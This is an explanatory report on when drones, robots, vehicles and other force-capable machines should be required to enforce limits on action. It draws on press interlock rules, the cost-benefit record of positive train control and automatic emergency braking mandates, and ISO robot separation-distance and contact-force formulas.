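# When drones, robots and other autonomous machines should be required to have enforced limits on action

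## What it means for a machine to enforce a limit

A machine enforces a limit when it blocks, changes or stops any command that would cross it. For example, a lift does this by staying still while its doors are open. Speed-limit signs, manuals and statutes also set limits, but a machine can cross those if the person in charge does not comply.

This report concerns force-capable systems, meaning machines whose actions can injure people or damage property, such as drones, robots, vehicles, aircraft and weapons. Freshfields' *Embodied AI decoded #1* (2026), a law firm's survey of the rules on robotics, uses a similar term, "embodied AI", for AI that operates in a physical form and can sense, move in and interact with the real world. "Force-capable systems" is broader because it includes machines with no software, such as a metal press that can crush a hand. In a growing number of force-capable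 systems, software rather than a person chooses each movement. Regulators then have to decide when such a machine must have a limit that holds whatever its controller or operator commands.

### A press that cannot close on a hand

A mechanical power press drives a heavy slide down onto a die to cut or shape metal, and the operator often feeds the pieces in by hand. A clutch connects the slide to the motor, and a brake stops the slide. The US rule for these machines, *Mechanical power presses* in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), allows several kinds of protection. One is a movable guard wired or linked to the clutch so that nobody can engage the clutch while the guard is out of position, however often they push the button. This is an interlock, a device that makes a hazardous action impossible until a stated condition holds. In this case, the condition is that the guard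 is closed.

An interlock that only blocks the start would not protect someone who opens the guard halfway through a stroke. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, therefore requires an interlock to prevent the machine from starting until the guard is closed, and to give a stop command whenever the guard is no longer closed. If a person could reach the moving parts before they come to rest, the guard must also lock and stay locked until the danger has passed. The Regulation also requires the machine to stop, or not to start, if a component of the guard is missing or fails, so a broken wire has the same effect as an open guard.

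Engineers call the part of a machine that does this kind of job, preventing or stopping one particular hazardous event, a safety function.

### Four ways to prevent a harmful action

The simplest way to keep hands out of a press is to tell the operator not to put them there. An instruction costs almost nothing, but it works only if the operator has read it, remembers it and follows it, even at the end of a long shift.

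A warning, such as a light or a buzzer, relies less on memory. It needs a device that detects the danger, a person who notices the signal, and enough time for that person to act. The European Union requires a signal before a machine starts if the operator cannot see whether anyone is in the danger zone and the controls cannot block the start. The people exposed must have time to get out or to prevent the start. A buzzer that sounds a quarter of a second before the slide comes down would not give them enough time.

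When software selects a machine's movements, a developer can also train the controller to avoid the harmful action, for instance by showing it many examples of safe behaviour or penalising collisions in simulation. This protection does not require anyone to read or notice anything, but it depends on how well the training carries over to situations that were not in the training data.

The remaining way to limit a machine is to make it unable to take the prohibited action. The limit then depends on hardware and software that must work when needed and that nobody has disabled or bypassed, rather than on the operator's attention and the controller's training.

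Workplace safety has long ranked measures along similar lines. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US public health agency CDC, lists five levels in order of preference: eliminating the hazard, substituting something safer, engineering controls, administrative controls, and personal protective equipment. The top three rank higher because they work "without significant human interaction", while the other two need continuing effort from workers and supervisors. An interlock is an engineering control, and an instruction is an administrative one. A warning light is engineered, but it protects nobody until somebody reacts, so it belongs nearer to the instruction. Training a machine's controller has no obvious place in the scheme. Like an engineering control, it requires no effort from the worker, but it works by making good behaviour likely, as does staff training, which is an administrative control.

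The European Regulation puts removal of the hazard first, protective measures such as enforced limits second, and information for users last. Even among guards, the interlock is a second choice. *Introduction to machinery safety*, from Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, tells employers to enclose dangerous parts behind fixed guards, held on with screws or bolts, whenever that is practical, and to use interlocks when it is not. A fixed guard has no sensor to fail. A motor too weak to hurt anyone is better still, because it removes the hazard.

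Some hazards, however, cannot be fully enclosed. HSE's *General Work Equipment* points out that even on a fully guarded circular saw, part of the blade must stay accessible for the saw to cut. Protection from that part of the blade depends on the operator's skill and the use of a push stick.

### The parts of an enforced limit

Process plants, such as refineries, have standard terms for this. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems* describes a safety system as a combination of sensors, logic solvers and final elements (the valve or brake that acts). The system's purposes include taking a process to a safe state when specified conditions are violated and letting it proceed only when conditions allow. Together with the condition and the safe state, these three components make up the five parts of an enforced limit. The press has all five, and so does a mobile robot driving down a warehouse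 aisle. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) works through the robot example in numbers.

| Part | Interlocked press | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The guard is closed | The clear distance ahead exceeds the stopping distance |
| Sensor | A switch on the guard | Range sensors, with a map |
| Logic | A circuit that permits the clutch only when the switch is closed | Software that compares the two distances |
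| Actuator | Clutch and brake | Drive motors and brakes |
| Safe state | Slide stopped and held | Robot standing still |

The condition has to be something a sensor can measure. "Do not hit people" is an aim. Or turns it into a condition by calculating how far the robot travels before it stops:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking deceleration) + margin

A robot moving at 1.2 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.25 seconds, braking of 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, needs 0.95 metres of clear floor to stop. If a pallet blocks the view and the robot can rely on only 0.8 metres, the command must not go through as it stands. The five possible outcomes that Or lists are to authorise the command, modify it, block it, switch to a fallback, or escalate to a human. Modifying the command would be enough here, because at 1.0 metre per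 second the robot needs only 0.76 metres.

A limit can fail at the actuator even when its other parts work. Instead of a guard, some presses use a light curtain or similar device that stops the slide when a hand enters the sensing field. The press rule in the eCFR requires the field to be farther from the die than a hand moving at 63 inches per second would travel while the press stops. For a press that stops in 0.25 seconds, that is just under 16 inches (40 centimetres). If the brake wears and the stopping time rises to 0.35 seconds, the distance becomes 22 inches, and a curtain still mounted at 16 inches is too close to protect the operator. When operators put their hands into the press and such a device is the safeguard, the rule therefore requires a monitor that checks the brake on every stroke and blocks the next stroke if the distance is no longer sufficient. The rule also bans these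 devices on presses with a full revolution clutch, because once engaged, the clutch carries the slide through a whole stroke even if the device detects a hand.

The safe state for a press seems simple. Its brake must engage by itself and need power to release, so a power cut leaves the slide held. Other machines have no equally simple safe state. A drone falls if its motors stop, and a robot arm that goes limp drops what it is carrying. The European Union requires that a power failure not cause a held piece to fall.

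### Hard limits, soft limits and two kinds of error

A machine's operating envelope is the range of speeds, forces, positions and conditions within which it may act. A hard limit on that envelope is one the operator cannot override during use. A soft limit warns or resists the operator but can be overridden, as when an accelerator pedal stiffens at the speed limit but gives way to a firmer push. Both are useful, but only a hard limit stops an operator who is confused or determined to exceed it.

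An override is an action by an authorised person that sets a limit aside. Even machines with hard limits in normal use often need one for maintenance, when a fitter has to watch the mechanism move with the guard off. The European Union permits this through a mode selector, which must simultaneously disable all other modes, allow hazardous movement only while someone holds a control down, restrict that movement to reduced-risk conditions, and prevent anything from setting the machine off through its sensors. Such an override replaces one set of limits with another. It differs from an exception written into the limit, such as the press rule's permission to switch off a light curtain on the upstroke, when the slide is moving away from the die.

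A limit can fail in two ways. In a missed intervention, it does not act when there is a hazard. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift whose AI is supposed to detect an imminent collision and brake. A worker steps out from behind a stack of boxes, but the system does not recognise a person and the forklift does not brake. In a false intervention, the limit acts when there is no hazard, as when the forklift brakes hard for a shadow.

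For a given sensor, a limit that blocks fewer safe commands usually allows more unsafe ones. Suppose the warehouse robot measures 1.2 metres of clear floor. If the measurement could be wrong by 0.1 metres, the robot can assume 1.1 metres are clear and may proceed at full speed. If dust on the lens raises the possible error to 0.3 metres, it can assume only 0.9, and a strict limit blocks the command even if nothing is in the way. With a less strict limit, the robot would keep moving but occasionally hit something.

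False interventions can lead to harm because people work around safeguards that get in their way. HSE warns employers that inconvenient or easily overridden safeguards can encourage workers to risk injury, and CDC lists not making the work harder as one feature of an effective engineering control. If a limit trips ten times a shift, workers may well disable it, and it will then no longer stop the machine when there is real danger.

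### Why learned controllers sharpen the question

A learned controller is control software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers. If engineers wrote the rules, an inspector can find the line of code that caps the speed and check it. A trained neural network has no such line, because its behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers that nobody chose individually. *Certifiable Safety Techniques in Mobile Robots* (Strawn and Sokol, 2023) describes how this opacity makes decisions hard to explain, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable for them.

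The way developers train these controllers adds to the difficulty. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey of large trained models in robots, observes that training usually rewards a model for predicting data well and does not explicitly measure physical risk. A model can become very good at producing plausible movements without any guarantee that it will respect joint limits or keep a safe distance from obstacles. Modest changes in lighting or sensor noise can cause a wrong action. Testing helps, but it covers only the situations the testers thought of, whereas with written rules an engineer can at least reason about the situations that weren't tested.

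A model may rate an action as highly likely, but this does not imply that the action is safe to authorise, as Or states formally. The concern is a silent failure, in which the machine runs normally while relying on a wrong picture of its surroundings.

The argument for putting the limit outside the learned controller is that engineers can then specify and test it separately. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) argues that safeguards built into the controlling software are impossible to audit and get tangled with the software's other functions. The head of a company in this field, Or, also wants an independent boundary between the model and the hardware. European law takes a similar position on one matter. Machines with "self-evolving" behaviour must stay within their "defined task and movement space", and neither the machine nor its operator may change the settings of a safety function where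 that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning.

I find the argument persuasive for limits on speed, force and position, but it has two weak points.

 

Separation helps only if the limit has sound evidence of its own. In Or's warehouse, an out-of-date map shows a clear aisle, the model proposes a shortcut, and a low-level controller that relies on the same map lets the command through. An outside limit can also enforce only what someone has expressed in terms it can evaluate, such as distance and speed. Whether a robot should hand a particular object to a particular child can't be expressed that way, at least not yet. Strawn and Sokol similarly remark that risk regulation in general works best on problems that people can quantify.

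Sometimes the limit itself contains a learned part, as on the imagined forklift, where the AI is the sensor. The European Union does not let makers rely on their internal checks alone for safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. According to Ståhl and Romani, amendments in May 2026 removed machinery from the directly applicable high-risk regime of the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission has until August 2028 to write AI-specific safeguards into the machinery rules.

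### The decisions a rule-writer faces

Anyone drafting a requirement has to settle the following matters, roughly in this order, because each answer constrains the next.

1. **Whether to require a limit at all.** The press rule in the eCFR demands protection on every operation, except where the opening is a quarter of an inch (6 millimetres) or less.
2. **What to limit, and at what value.** For a robot near people the quantity may be speed, force or reach. For a drone it is often position, through a geofence, a boundary on a map that the drone's software detects and either warns about or refuses to cross. For robots that take instructions in ordinary language, the hazard may lie in the task itself, which is much harder to measure.
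3. **How reliable the limit must be.** Where the press rule requires a reliable control system, a fault must leave the stop working and must block the next stroke until someone corrects it. Other fields set a number, the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a safety function fails to act when it is needed.
4. **How to build it around a controller that nobody can fully check.** One design is runtime assurance, in which a simple, checked monitor watches a complex controller and hands control to a backup before the machine breaks a limit.
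5. **What the machine does when it reaches the limit.** Stopping suits a press, but it may be the wrong answer for a car on a motorway.
6. **Who may override the limit, and how.** On presses with two-hand controls, which keep both of the operator's hands busy during the stroke, only a supervisor or safety engineer may be able to move the controls.
7. **How anyone can tell that the limit works.** Before sale this is the job of conformity assessment, the procedure by which a maker or an outside body shows that a product meets the legal requirements. After sale, brakes wear, software changes and people tamper, so somebody has to keep checking.

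## Deciding whether a hazard calls for a required limit

A required limit adds cost to every machine it covers, including the many that would never have hurt anyone, so a regulator needs grounds for thinking the harm prevented is worth the money. One US mandate makes trains brake when their drivers miss a signal, although the government's own economist put its safety benefits at about a twentieth of its cost. The government put the benefits of a similar mandate for cars, which makes them brake when their drivers miss an obstacle, at roughly twenty times the cost.

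### What a regulator has to find out

A limit may prevent only a small part of the harm a machine does. In the ten years to February 2016, 7,695 people died in rail-related accidents in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Positive Train Control (PTC)*. About 95% of them were trespassing on the tracks or died at road crossings, and only 75 were passengers. A system that keeps trains apart would have saved some of the passengers but almost none of the others.

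It also matters who bears the harm. A train driver knows the risks of the job and is paid to take them, but a family living near the line hasn't agreed to the risk of a chlorine tank bursting. This affects incentives as well as fairness, because buyers pay more readily for their own safety than for a stranger's. In its car-braking rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) doubted that braking for pedestrians would spread as fast as braking for other cars had, since the person it protects is outside the vehicle.

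The decision also depends on whether a person can intervene in time. A car at 60 mph covers 88 feet per second, so a driver who glances at a phone for two seconds travels 176 feet before starting to react. A heavy freight train can need several miles to stop, which is why each signal also indicates what the next one will show. A driver who misses that advance notice may be unable to stop in time. Even when people have enough time to intervene, relying on them is not sufficient if they predictably fail to act.

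The machine must also be able to measure the unsafe action, and the regulator should check the proposed condition against the accidents it is meant to stop. In December 2013 a commuter train in the Bronx entered a curve with a 30 mph limit at 82 mph and derailed, killing four people. The line already had an automatic control system, but it was designed to prevent collisions, so it did not restrict a train's speed when no other train was near.

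A limit also needs a safe state for the machine to enter when the limit is enforced. A stopped train is usually safe, but for some machines every available response carries a serious risk. If no response is safer than carrying on, enforcing the limit only replaces one risk with another.

False interventions can cancel a limit's benefit. Suppose a limit prevents ten injuries a year across a fleet but also acts 100,000 times a year when there is no hazard. If one in 5,000 of those false interventions injures somebody, the limit causes twenty injuries a year while preventing ten. The harm can also occur outside the system being limited. If a rail system brakes too cautiously, the line can carry fewer trains, and passengers who switch to cars face more danger.

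Finally, the regulator has to ask whether training, liability or an outcome standard would work as well as a required limit. It should compare the limit with what operators and makers would do without it, since they would usually take some precautions anyway.

### How positive train control stops a train

US law defines positive train control as a system that prevents four kinds of accident: collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, trains entering a work zone, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position. The law does not prescribe the technology, but the systems work in broadly the same way.

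A dispatcher gives each train authority to travel as far as a certain point. Radio links and transponders along the track send that authority and the speed restrictions ahead to equipment in the locomotive, which shows the driver what is coming. If the train is about to exceed its authority or a speed restriction and the driver does not respond, the equipment slows or stops it. The equipment has to start braking well before the limit, at a distance that depends on the train's speed and weight, the gradient, the condition of the brakes and the grip between wheel and rail.

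In 1922 the federal government ordered 49 railroads to install automatic stop or control devices on some of their lines. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot make rules. It began asking for a modern version of these devices in 1970, after a head-on collision between two commuter trains killed four people in Connecticut, and kept asking for nearly forty years.

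Two accidents increased political support for requiring positive train control. In January 2005, a freight train in Graniteville, South Carolina, ran through a hand-operated switch left in the wrong position and hit a parked train. A tank car ruptured, releasing chlorine that killed nine people and forced about 5,400 from their homes. On 12 September 2008, a commuter train in Chatsworth, California, passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Investigators believe the commuter train's driver was texting. Congress already had a rail safety bill in progress, and the Rail Safety Improvement Act became law less than five weeks after the crash. It required positive train control on most passenger lines and on the largest freight railroads' busier lines that carry cargo toxic to inhale.

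### Why the rail regulator had advised against a mandate

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) had studied the question for Congress in 1994 and 2004. Both times it concluded that, under normal cost-benefit principles, direct safety benefits alone could not justify an immediate mandate, because the accidents were too few and the equipment too expensive.

The new law required the agency to write the rule regardless, and to publish an analysis of it. The calculation in *Positive Train Control Systems* (Roskind 2009) starts with 728 accidents between 1988 and 2001 that a working group of officials and industry representatives judged the system could have prevented. Those accidents cost about $64 million a year, counting each death at $6 million. Roskind then added five disasters from the previous forty years, including Graniteville and Chatsworth. The five disasters killed 106 people and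 cost about $45 million a year when spread over that period, which brought the total to $108.5 million a year.

Roskind assumed that other safety measures had already dealt with a quarter of that amount, and that the new system would prevent 80% of the rest. The system would therefore save 60% of the total, or about $65 million a year. Maintenance alone would cost $816 million a year.

Over twenty years, and after discounting (which gives money less weight the later it arrives), the estimates were as follows.

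| Discount rate | Cost | Safety benefit | Cost per dollar of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $13.2 billion | $674 million | about $20 |
| 7% | $9.5 billion | $440 million | about $22 |

Assigning a higher value to a life would not easily change this conclusion. For the benefits to cover the cost of maintenance alone, the FRA would have had to multiply its values for deaths and injuries by more than 17, which would have put the value of a life at about $105 million.

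Roskind estimated that total benefits could overtake costs within 20 to 25 years if railroads used the new data to save fuel and run trains more punctually, and freight then moved from trucks to rail. But these gains depended on extra technology that railroads had not yet got working, and the Congressional Research Service expected little or no business benefit from the simpler systems that most railroads installed.

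### The Mercatus criticism and the reply to it

The sharpest criticism of the mandate comes from Ellig and Horney (2016), who worked with the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that generally favours markets over regulation. *Preventing a Regulatory Train Wreck* mostly criticises Congress. Ellig and Horney went through six hearings and two committee reports and found no comparison of the mandate with other ways of reducing human error. Only one FRA witness mentioned the agency's 2004 study. Nobody explained why railroads, which pay for much of the damage when trains crash, wouldn't buy the system without a mandate if it was worth having.

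An earlier scorecard, the Mercatus Center's *Positive Train Control*, gave the FRA's 2009 proposal 26 out of 60 points, including 0 out of 5 for identifying a market failure or other systemic problem.

The complaint about missing analysis seems right, though there was a plausible market failure to describe. Passenger and freight companies share track, and when each company's spending protects people only if the others spend too, all of them may invest too little. The FRA had pointed out in 1998 that a passenger railroad could not make its trains much safer unless the freight railroads on the same line also invested. At Chatsworth, the cost of equipping the freight locomotives was reportedly one reason the line had no automatic system.

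Defenders of the mandate reply, with good evidence, that cost-benefit analysis undercounts rare disasters. Major crashes take a long time to investigate, so their database entries often read "under investigation" and searches by cause miss them. Roskind found that most of the notable accidents were absent from the original data for this reason, or because they were so rare that none fell in the period studied. Adding the five disasters raised the yearly cost of preventable accidents by about 70%.

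That correction is large but far too small to close the gap. For the benefits to cover maintenance, disasters like those five would have to happen about 29 times as often, or three to four times a year instead of once in eight years. Alternatively, the system would have to prevent something far worse than anything on record. At Roskind's average of $16.8 million in total damage per death, a disaster that occurs once in forty years would need to kill about 1,800 people. A chlorine release in a crowded city might conceivably do that. An estimate built from past accidents leaves out that possibility, so a regulator who takes it seriously should estimate how likely it is.

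Defenders also say the analysis leaves out public trust. Roskind's categories of benefit range from deaths and injuries to train delays and evacuations, but they don't include passengers who stop taking the train after a crash or towns that no longer want chlorine passing through. These losses are real, but they would have to total about $750 million a year to close the gap, and the cost of the system can also drive passengers away if it leads to higher fares or fewer trains.

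A narrower mandate would have kept most of the benefit. In 2012 the FRA exempted from the rule about 10,000 miles of track that would carry neither passengers nor toxic cargo. The agency estimated that the change would save about $620 million over twenty years and give up between $19 million and $27 million in safety benefits, according to Ellig and Horney's summary.

### Missed deadlines and the record since

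Most railroads could not meet the deadline of 31 December 2015 that Congress had set. They had trouble testing so many connected parts, obtaining radio frequencies in cities, and making one company's trains work on another's track. Two months before the deadline, Congress extended it to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that had installed all the hardware. By the middle of 2018, the system was working on 66% of the required freight route miles but only 2% of the passenger network. By then, the FRA's estimate of the total cost had reached about $14 billion.

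During the wait, people died in accidents of the kind the system was meant to prevent. In May 2015 a train in Philadelphia entered a curve with a 50 mph limit at 106 mph and derailed, killing eight passengers. Fatal accidents followed in Washington State in December 2017 and in South Carolina in February 2018, both at places where the system was being installed but was not yet operating.

The railroads had the system running on all the required lines by the end of 2020, which is too recent to show whether it prevents disasters. If the system did nothing and disasters happened once every eight years on average, the chance of six years without one would still be nearly 50%. Smaller accidents are a better test. The working group's 728 accidents amount to 52 a year, and a system that prevented 80% of them would reduce that to about ten, which should be noticeable within a year or two. The Mercatus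 scorecard criticised the FRA for proposing no such measure of success, and without that count the benefit figures remain forecasts.

Two foreign rail accidents are a reason not to take the 80% for granted. After a deadly derailment in Japan in 2005, auditors found that the automatic speed thresholds on many curves were set too high to keep a train on the track. In Spain in 2013, 79 people died when a train took a curve too fast. Investigators found that staff had switched off the train's control system because it was not working properly.

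### Automatic emergency braking in cars

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024, requires automatic emergency braking on all new cars and light trucks. The system uses sensors to detect an imminent crash with a vehicle or pedestrian ahead. It warns the driver, brakes if the driver does nothing, and adds force if the driver brakes too gently. Carmakers may not fit a switch just for turning the system off, except for police use.

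NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year, at an annual cost of about $354 million. The cost is low because most new cars already carry the necessary sensors. The agency expected manufacturers to comply mainly by improving software and to add a second radar to about 5% of vehicles.

| | Positive train control | Automatic emergency braking |
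|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | about $900 million | about $354 million |
| Deaths prevented per year | about 4 | 362 |
| Value placed on a life | $6 million | $11.6 million |
| Safety benefit per dollar of cost | about 5 cents | $17 to $21 |
| New equipment | On locomotives, along tracks and in control offices | Mostly software |

The different values placed on a life explain little of the contrast. Doubling the value used for rail would still leave the rail benefits at about a tenth of the cost.

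A regulator could object that carmakers were fitting the brakes anyway. In 2016 twenty of them promised to put automatic braking on nearly all their light vehicles, and *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have now kept the promise in full. The report comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body that helped broker the pledge. IIHS had earlier estimated that these systems halve front-to-rear crashes and that pedestrian systems cut pedestrian crashes by 25% to 27%.

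The pledge is much weaker than the standard. A system qualifies if it cuts the car's speed by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. Standard 127 requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, and to detect pedestrians in the dark as well as in daylight. Most of the deaths occur at speeds above 25 mph, and 77% of pedestrian deaths occur in the dark. Nearly every new car already has some automatic braking, so the mandate's benefit comes from improving it. The 50% reduction that IIHS measured came largely from systems that carmakers fitted voluntarily, so it does not measure the standard's effect.

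Industry objections concern hardware, deadlines and unexpected braking. NHTSA first assumed that software alone would be enough, but commenters disagreed, and the agency added the cost of the extra radars. It also extended the main deadline from three years to five and capped the speeds at which the system must operate. In response to later petitions, NHTSA clarified the wording on warning signals and corrected a test, but it refused the other changes requested.

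Whether cars can meet the standard is still disputed. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* attributes the proposal to preliminary tests in which cars from the 2025 model year had difficulty avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts a new one, although the headline presents the extension as final. NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking, in which a car brakes hard for no reason and may be hit from behind.

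Safety campaigners oppose the delay. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), quoted in Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026), calls it "an unnecessary delay" and points out that the same department is hurrying to approve driverless cars that rely on automatic braking. By NHTSA's 2024 estimate, each year of delay could lead to as many as 362 additional deaths. The real number is probably lower, because some carmakers will comply early and because the estimate assumed technology that, judging by the new tests, is not quite ready.

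Higher equipment costs alone would be unlikely to overturn the case for the standard, since they could rise about seventeenfold before matching the benefits, even at the less favourable discount rate. Frequent false braking is the more serious threat because it would reduce the benefits.

### Mandate, outcome standard, liability or ban

The case for mandating a limit is strongest when the people at risk are not the ones buying the machine, as with pedestrians, or when one operator's limit is of little use unless others have it too, as on shared railway track. A mandate also covers the makers who would otherwise be the last to adopt the limit. NHTSA found that only about 70% of vehicles had stability control and rear-view systems while these were part of its consumer ratings programme.

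An **outcome standard** states what must not happen and leaves the method to the operator, who usually knows more about the machine than the regulator does. In 2012, a House committee approved a bill that would have let railroads, on track without passenger trains, use any measure that reduced the risk of a toxic release as much as positive train control would. A railroad might have slowed its trains or inspected the track more often, for much less money. Outcome standards are hard to enforce when the accident is rare. Nobody can confirm within a few years that an operator has prevented an accident that happens once in a decade, so the regulator ends up relying on the operator's risk model. Enforcement is easier when a tester can stage the event, as NHTSA does by driving cars at dummies. Standard 127 is a mixture, since it requires an automatic brake but judges it by whether the car hits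 the target.

Those who would **rely on operators and liability** can argue that a company that pays the full cost of its accidents already has a reason to buy every limit worth its price. On Roskind's figures, a railroad that declined to spend $816 million a year to avoid $65 million of harm made a sensible decision. Ellig and Horney add that railroads cut accidents from human error by 91% between 1978 and 2005 "on their own", but the committee document they cite credits mandated training, which weakens that evidence. Liability also works badly when the damage exceeds what the company can pay, or when victims cannot show what went wrong, a particular worry with learned controllers.

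A **ban** makes sense when the possible harm is grave and the machine has either no condition it can measure or no safe state to enter. A ban needs no sensor and is comparatively easy to inspect, which is partly why drone no-fly zones and proposals to prohibit some autonomous weapons are appealing. But everyone loses the benefits of the banned use.

A conditional ban avoids some of that loss. Since 1947, US passenger trains have needed an automatic stop, automatic control or in-cab signal system to travel at 80 mph or more. A railroad that considers the equipment too expensive can run its trains at 79 mph. A rule like this helps when a new kind of machine has little accident history. The regulator has to identify a speed, place or load at which the machine is acceptably safe without an enforced limit, but doesn't need to know exactly what the limit is worth. Operators can decide whether going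 beyond that point is worth the price of the equipment.

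## Limiting the speed, force and reach of robots near people

A limit on a hazard has to be written in quantities a machine can measure. A robot arm near people may hit someone or crush them against a wall. To prevent this, engineers can limit how far the arm reaches, how close it comes to a person, how fast it moves and how hard it pushes. These limits work the same way whether an engineer's program or a language model chose the movement.

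The main standards for factory robots come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 10218 has one part for the robot and another for its installation. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification, added methods for robots that share space with people. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218 and finds that the new one absorbs ISO/TS 15066. The specification's distance formula is now a binding part of the standard, but its table of force limits is still advisory.

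The 2025 edition also drops the term "collaborative robot". A light arm with rounded edges can still injure someone if it holds a blade, so the standard now applies the word "collaborative" only to a whole application, including the tool, the task and the layout.

### Four ways to work beside a robot

Limiting reach is often the simplest measure. Mechanical stops or monitored software limits can confine a robot arm to part of the space it could otherwise reach. If nobody can enter that part, the arm can move at full speed. If people have to enter it, the standards include four methods for protecting them.

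In a monitored stop, the robot halts before a person enters its space and stays still until they leave. Its motors can stay on because a safety function checks that it does not move. This suits jobs such as loading a part by hand between cycles. In hand guiding, the arm moves only as a person steers it by hand.

Speed and separation monitoring lets the robot keep working with people nearby, but the robot has to slow down as they approach and stop before they can touch it. The distances it must keep are calculated from timing and geometry. Power and force limiting allows contact if the force and pressure stay below set thresholds, which come largely from experiments in which researchers pressed on volunteers until they felt pain.

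### The distance at which a robot must start to stop

ISO/TS 15066 defines a protective separation distance, which *Safe physical HRI* (2019) quotes as the "shortest permissible distance" between a moving hazardous part and any person. It has to cover everything that happens between detection and standstill:

separation distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + braking distance + allowances

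The allowances cover how far a hand can get into the sensing field before the sensor detects it, and errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot. If the system does not measure the person's speed, the standard value is 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk. The table applies the formula to a robot at two speeds.

| | Robot at 1.0 m/s | Robot at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
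| Stopping time | 0.3 s | 0.1 s |
| Distance the person walks | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.32 m |
| Robot's travel before braking | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 m |
| Braking distance | 0.15 m | 0.0125 m |
| Allowances | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Separation distance | **1.09 m** | **about 0.56 m** |

The faster robot must begin to stop when the person is 1.09 metres away. Cutting its speed by three quarters roughly halves that distance, but each movement then takes four times as long. Slowing down further saves little space. Even a robot that is barely moving needs 0.36 metres, because the person keeps walking during the reaction time and the allowances don't shrink. A slower sensor also increases the distance, by 0.26 metres for each extra tenth of a second of reaction time at the higher speed, since both the person and the robot are still moving.

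The robot can slow down gradually as a person approaches. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a laser scanner watches an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at full speed while both are clear, slows in proportion as a person crosses the warning field, and stops when they enter the protective field. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) rearranges the formula to give the highest safe speed at each distance. With the faster robot's brakes, a gap of 0.8 metres allows a speed of about 0.65 metres per second.

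Better sensing can save much more space. Factories usually surround a robot with a light curtain and stop the robot when anyone crosses the curtain, according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024). If a system instead tracks the person continuously and calculates everywhere the person and the robot could reach, the robot can keep working with someone only about 0.2 metres away.

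Anyone who checks such a calculation should make sure that the inputs are consistent with each other. A worked example in *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives a distance of 0.236 metres for a robot moving at 5 metres per second, before allowing for errors in the person's position. It uses a stopping time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping distance of 0.05 metres. But a robot that brakes at a constant rate from that speed in that time travels 0.25 metres, which would bring the total to about 0.44 metres.

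The walking speed is also an assumption. Someone running at 3 metres per second covers 1.2 metres while the faster robot reacts and stops, so the required distance rises from 1.09 to 1.65 metres. A person can still run into a stopped robot, whatever the separation distance.

### From a pain threshold to a speed limit

*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) traces the origin of the contact limits in ISO/TS 15066. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. Recommendations from Germany's accident insurers supplied further values. Both sources dealt with slow, sustained pressure, but a moving robot's first contact with a person is an impact. The specification therefore allows at least twice the force and pressure for impacts shorter than half a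 second.

A robot that waits to measure the force of a collision may react too late, so engineers convert the force limit into a speed limit. They treat the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, where the spring represents flesh. On contact, the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed, and the force peaks at that moment. Setting the energy in the spring equal to the most it can hold without exceeding the force limit gives:

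maximum speed = (force limit ÷ √stiffness) × √(1 ÷ robot's mass + 1 ÷ body part's mass)

The masses are effective masses, meaning the inertia at the point of contact. For example, the specification gives the thigh a mass of 75 kilograms, the mass of the whole body, because a standing person's leg cannot easily recoil. It calculates the robot's effective mass by adding half the mass of the moving parts to the mass of the load.

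The resulting speed limit can be restrictive where a robot could hit someone's face. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) reproduces the specification's values for the face: a force limit of 65 newtons (about the weight of a 6.6-kilogram object), a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and a mass of 4.4 kilograms. An arm with 16 kilograms of moving parts and a 2-kilogram load has an effective mass of 10 kilograms, so it may approach a face at no more than 0.14 metres per second, less than a tenth of walking speed.

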